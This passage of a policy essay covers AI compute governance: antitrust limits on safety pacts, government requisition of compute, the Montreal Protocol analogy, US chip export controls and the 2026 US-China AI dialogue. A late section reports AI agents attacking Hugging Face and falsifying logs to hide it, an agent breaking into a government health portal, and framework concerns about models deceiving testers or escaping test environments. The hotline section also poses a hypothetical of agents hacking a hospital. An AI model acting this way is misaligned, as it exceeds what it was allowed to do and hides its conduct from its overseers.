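The charter was still on OpenAI's website after the company reorganized as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. NDTV Profit's and Mint's accounts of OpenAI's November 2026 post don't mention the promise, and it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by it.

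OpenAI could easily avoid the clause in its charter, even if the clause still stands. The company itself decides whether a rival is safe enough, close enough to success and ahead of OpenAI. When the leading developers are only months apart, each can claim to be as close as the others. The charter isn't a contract, so a rival probably couldn't sue to enforce it. In principle the clause could apply to an international laboratory, but OpenAI could offer its researchers and algorithms more easily than the chips it rents.

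### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 bars American competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. Safety is a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, despite its argument that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings.

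No court has decided whether an agreement to delay AI training would break this rule. Courts are more tolerant of shared technical standards than of agreements to sell less, so a common safety test would be less risky than a common date for the next model. Lawyers have begun to advise companies on the difference, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

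Amodei is therefore right that some forms of coordination need government help. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption or order every developer to wait. Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, the president can also sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and give the participants a defense against antitrust claims. Antitrust law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done, or from asking Congress to make everyone slow down.

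### How a government could take compute

The simplest way for the government to get computing power is to buy it. At the 2025 price of an H100, enough chips to match what OpenAI was using at the end of that year would cost about $54 billion, not including buildings and electricity. The government might have to wait for the chips, because developers have already reserved so much of the future supply.

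Buying the developers would cost far more and bring in few chips. Head Topics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny* values Anthropic at $1.6 trillion and estimates that taking over the riskiest companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, would cost trillions. The government would get their models and staff, but it would also take on Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public take half of the major AI companies and hold the shares in a $7 trillion fund. A government with half the votes could block a dangerous project, but it would have to win over other shareholders or pass a law to give the company's chips to an international laboratory.

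Emergency powers would be quicker. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', so it could demand computing time and pay for it, but the government probably couldn't take over data centers without a new law. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress.

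The railroads in the First World War are a more useful precedent. The federal government took control of them in December 1917, ran them until March 1920 and paid their owners a rent based on earlier profits. The government could similarly requisition a share of computing time for a joint laboratory and leave the chips where they are.

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, normally at market value. OpenAI's reported cloud spending in 2025 works out to roughly $10,000 per H100-equivalent for the year. At that price, a tenth of the world's compute at the end of 2025 would cost about $20 billion a year.

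The US government could easily afford this, but many companies would object. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute, so a payment equal to the market rent would replace less than half of its revenue from the average chip. The loss would be larger for chips that serve customers, and for chips used in research it would depend on the value of a model that doesn't exist yet.

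A cap on training would cost the government much less than a transfer of chips, because American courts rarely order compensation for a regulation that leaves owners with some profitable use of their property. The government could also apply the cap to American companies' data centers abroad, where seizing the chips would be much harder.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chemical companies once completely gave up a profitable product, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These gases damaged the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production before the end of the century. Later amendments ended nearly all production in rich countries by 1996.

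DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, resisted limits for years before supporting an international limit in 1986. In March 1988, after scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning, it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont cut back its research on CFC substitutes around 1980 because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained legal. In 1987 it had promising chemicals but not yet a full range of commercial products, so the common explanation that it already had substitutes to sell is only partly right. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the prospect of regulation drove much of the research that followed. DuPont needed to believe that it could sell something else and that the rules would stop competitors from undercutting it with CFCs.

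The treaty gave governments reasons to join as well. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a fund that richer countries paid into.

The limits on CFCs even helped producers for a while, because scarcity raised the price of what they could still sell. The US government taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to capture this profit. A limit on making new AI chips could similarly raise the price of renting existing ones, so cloud owners might support it even if chip makers opposed it. A limit on training would lower that price by reducing demand for the chips.

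CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales. Google and Microsoft are more like DuPont than Anthropic is, because they have large businesses that don't depend on the next model. Anthropic could go on selling its existing models, and in the first half of 2026 it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. But if a cap stopped the leaders from improving their models, competitors would catch up and prices would fall, while Anthropic would still have to pay for compute.

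Governments could soften this by phasing in a cap, as they did with CFCs. But about half of Anthropic's commitments will still be unpaid at the end of 2030, so if governments waited for the contracts to run out, companies could build several more generations of models before the cap took effect.

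## The United States and China, chip controls and the 2026 dialogue

The only large restriction on compute now in force applies to one side of the race. Since October 2022 the United States has limited the AI chips that companies may sell to China. It acted alone to keep its lead. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks about the dangers of AI, but neither has publicly offered to limit its own computing power.

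### How the chip controls work

Exporters need a license from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send China any AI chip above a set performance level. The bureau measures performance by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip does per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The controls also cover many chips made abroad, because foreign factories depend on American technology.

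The American government was open about its aim. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the country had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" and now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". CSIS's *Seismic Shift* described the first chip controls, issued three weeks later, as an attempt to dramatically slow or even freeze China's development. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) called them "unilaterally imposed". Although the controls limit the same chips that an arms control agreement would, they are not such an agreement, because China did not agree to them and received nothing in return.

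### Four years of reversals

The Biden administration tightened the controls in October 2023 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and again in December 2024. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but allowed them again a few months later.

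In November 2025, during a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. It made a larger concession in January 2026. Until then, officials had by default denied applications to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review.

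The January rule attached conditions that resemble parts of a treaty. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before export. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list remote users in China and several other countries. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Half is a smaller share than Japan got in 1922, and American companies can also buy much better chips than the H200.

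Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was trying to build up its own chip industry and was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese companies have also gotten American computing power by buying smuggled chips or by renting chips in other countries, which was usually legal. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere. In 2026 American officials suspected it of sending Nvidia chips on to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from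 Indirect Access* (2026).

On 16 November, within days of the resignation, the administration released a rule on renting chips. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from restricted countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s.

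At the speed assumed in the 2025 draft treaty, 750 H100s could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 15 days, but a 10^26 FLOP run would take them more than four years. The rule would therefore be better at stopping Chinese companies from training the largest models abroad than at keeping them under the draft treaty's cap. The rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centers that share work, but a company might still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites.

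National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed. A data center that starts serving a restricted customer on that scale needs a license even if it bought its chips for another purpose. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies there are exempt if their suppliers send monthly reports listing the chips' type, number and final destination.

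These monthly reports would be useful for an international chip register, but for now only the US government receives them. An exemption for recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, will be harder to check because the same chips could train a language model at night, and the rule relies on paperwork and customer screening instead of inspectors.

The rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to tell cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export. The bureau had also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over remote access.

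### Do the controls help or hurt a treaty?

One view is that the controls give the United States something to trade. China has much less compute and would gain from better chips, so Washington could offer them in return for inspections and a cap. It could deliver the chips in monthly batches and stop as soon as inspectors found a violation, which would give China more reason to comply and limit the loss to the United States if China left the agreement.

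The American missiles traded away in the INF Treaty are a good precedent for bargaining with chip controls, but NATO had offered talks when it announced the missiles' deployment. The United States imposed the chip controls without offering to lift them if China accepted limits, and an administration that wants the largest possible lead would find it hard to make such an offer.

The chip controls may also be losing value in negotiations. President Donald Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips", and admitted that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The small number of H200 orders is consistent with this. China might still want the newest chips much more than H200s, but American officials are least willing to sell those.

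The opposing view is that the controls lead China to see any American proposal to slow AI development as another attempt to hold it back. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave Chinese officials a reason to think so when he called for both a slower pace and tighter limits on chip sales. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, expects Beijing to weigh such a plan's effects on competition as well as safety.

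The November rule damaged trust more immediately, because it took effect on the day Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China controls several minerals that chipmakers and other industries need, and its suspension of a ban on selling three of them to the United States was due to expire later that month. The meeting was still friendly. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks China needs good relations with Trump to prevent further controls.

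So the controls do seem to make China willing to talk. But a government can keep talking to delay the next restriction without agreeing to anything on AI. The controls would be more useful for a treaty if Washington said publicly what China could do to have them lifted.

### The September agreement

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the subject came up during their regular trade negotiations. American officials proposed a dialogue and a way for the two countries to notify each other of dangerous incidents. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

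Trump and Xi approved both ideas, and their governments announced them on 26 September. The two descriptions were similar, but the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese foreign ministry continued to call it AI. Here "super intelligence" means AI in general, and agreeing to talk about it does not mean agreeing to limit systems more capable than humans.

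Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. In early November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also wanted each side to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

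Bessent both leads the American side of the dialogue and heads the Treasury, which helped write the remote-access rule. The Commerce Department issued the rule but said pointedly that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had favored selling American chips to China.

### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety. China published its account the same day, while the American account came mostly from interviews and a press conference the next day.

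| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" |
| Incidents (September) | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Safety (November) | Trump: "We're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us" | Xi: the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks |
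| Human control (November) | Bessent: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |

Bessent's claim about military decisions is the most specific result of the meeting, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find it in any written statement. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in any military decision, but later in the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small attack. Xi's statement could cover much more than military AI, but does not say what either country would have to do.

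Trump gave no details of the "joint guardrails", but promising them was a change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win. At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

The White House had promised the next round of the dialogue by November. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen arguably met that deadline. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reported that a separate meeting of the two delegations was set for 27 November. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day, and no result is publicly known. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

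### Why this is not arms control

War on the Rocks (2026), an American publication on military affairs, classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid a war neither wants. The September agreement is not arms control because it has no limits, verification or enforcement. Both countries can train models of any size without admitting inspectors.

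Such measures can still be valuable. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly led to nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, which they used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. President Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. The Americans and Soviets also agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships, and later added centers for exchanging nuclear warnings. But governments can easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one such measure.

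An AI hotline would be most useful if a system attacked the other country without anyone ordering it to. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials might suspect the American government, and a quick call could prevent them from retaliating if they believed the caller. Sharing the agents' logs would help to prove that nobody had ordered the attack, but it could also reveal how the company's systems work and where they are weak.

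Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed by VOA, says each government would first need a law or system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise officials might learn of an attack from its victims. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be. A low threshold would fill the channel with minor warnings, while a high one could let a government keep quiet about the early signs of a dangerous failure.

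The Cold War record gives some reason to hope that talks like these lead to limits. The hotline of 1963 came nine years before the first treaties limiting the superpowers' nuclear arms. But during those years the superpowers were also building satellites that could count missiles, and the hotline did not help with verification. A US–China dialogue that included joint tests of ways to verify data centers would prepare for a treaty better than one limited to incident reports.

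### Why neither government will slow down

Trump says AI is "almost completely good" and that he will not allow rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent argues more defensively that American companies have to stay ahead because attackers are already using dangerous Chinese models and a strong lead is the best protection.

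China's position is less explicit. When Reuters asked its foreign ministry in September about calls to slow frontier AI, the spokesman answered that "threat narratives" and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Zhao reads this as an objection to how Amodei described China, not as a position on a slowdown. China's latest five-year plan includes a call to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, which suggests that it does not want to stop.

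Recent accidents have made both governments more worried. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. Trump replaced his cyber director in November during a series of technical outages, and said of superintelligence that the "problem is, it may be too super". According to War on the Rocks, a false AI-written intelligence report nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring.

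Chinese officials describe similar dangers in the third version of the country's AI safety framework, including models that improve themselves, deceive testers or escape from test environments. The framework recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is only guidance. The Chinese Communist Party has a further reason to worry about losing control of AI, because it regards such systems as a possible threat to its rule.

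The size of the American lead could also help or hinder cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, believes Trump feels free to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks cooperation is difficult because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

How each government expects the gap to change is probably more important than its present size. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a verified pause would preserve that lead. If American officials expect the lead to grow to twelve months, they give up six months by pausing. If they expect China to catch up, pausing preserves six months they would otherwise lose. For Chinese officials, the gains and losses are reversed. When both governments agree on the forecast, only one gives something up by pausing, so only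 that one has to fear the technology enough to accept the loss. When each expects to gain six months on the other, both think they would lose by pausing, and both have to be frightened enough to accept it.

Judging by a rough measure of hardware, American optimism seems to have some basis. Since 2022, the United States has received about seven times as much new compute as China. If China's stock of compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent world rate, it would take about two years to reach the current American level. But Chinese officials can point to their growing chip industry and to better algorithms, and outsiders cannot easily tell which government is right.

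### Could Washington commit itself?

Under the US Constitution, two-thirds of the senators present must vote for a treaty, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate approved the Washington Naval Treaty by 74 to 1, the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 and New START by 71 to 26, but in 1999 a treaty banning all nuclear tests got only 48 votes. An AI treaty would need support from many senators in both parties, which now compete to be tough on China.

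The president could try to bypass the Senate with an executive agreement, as Obama did with Iran, but the next president could leave it, as Trump did. A 1961 law also bars the president from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or a new law, although lawyers could dispute whether commercial AI chips are armaments. In any case, Congress would probably have to pass legislation before foreign inspectors could enter private data centers. Even a ratified treaty would give China limited assurance, because Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty without asking the Senate.

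Chip sales are easier for a president to trade. The controls are mostly regulations, so the administration can relax them without a vote in Congress, as it did with the H200. The next administration can tighten them just as quickly, so relaxing them is a poor reward for a Chinese commitment meant to last decades. Congress could make continued sales more reliable by writing them into law, but it is more likely to pass restrictions.

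The Republicans lost badly in the midterm elections of November 2026 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The new Congress, which takes office in January, may be more willing to restrict AI companies and less willing to make concessions to China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group says Democrats are signaling that they will push for stricter chip controls. Some Democrats want to stop the AI race. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence".

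Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed such a ban in a bill. A law needs only a majority in each house and the president's signature, but Trump would almost certainly veto a ban, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Opponents would also object that China could carry on under a purely American ban. Supporters could answer that the ban would show China that the United States was serious, and that Congress could make it conditional on Chinese restraint.

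The American public favors AI regulation more than the president does. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety even if these slowed development. Another poll that year, by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, found that about two-thirds thought superintelligence should never be built or should not be built until it was proven safe. In the 2026 midterms, voters from both parties also opposed unlimited construction of data centers. But people who dislike a data center because of its noise, or who want safer products, may not support a treaty that lets Chinese inspectors into American companies. These findings also don't measure how people would vote if a candidate called such a treaty a surrender.

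### What other countries can do

Most other governments have asked for shared rules but have little power to impose them. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly agreed to set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. The panel reviews evidence on non-military AI and cannot order anyone to stop a training run. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to conclude by 2026 a treaty banning weapons that kill without human control. The Security Council could in principle demand more, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

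China has presented itself as a supporter of this process. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, and it often says that all countries should have a say in AI. That year the United States told the United Nations that it rejected central control of AI by international bodies. China gives up little by supporting the process while no UN proposal limits its compute, but its support could make it more embarrassing to refuse to join an agreement later.

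Countries that make or host the hardware have more influence. The Netherlands and Taiwan could make it very difficult for a country that broke an agreement to build advanced chips, though both depend on American protection. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use. If other host countries required the same disclosures and compared records, they could start a partial chip register before the United States and China agreed on anything.

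That influence may shrink. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad and threatened to penalize any that tried. If he follows through, inspectors would have fewer countries to cover, but countries such as Malaysia would have fewer new chips to count and less to offer or withhold in negotiations.
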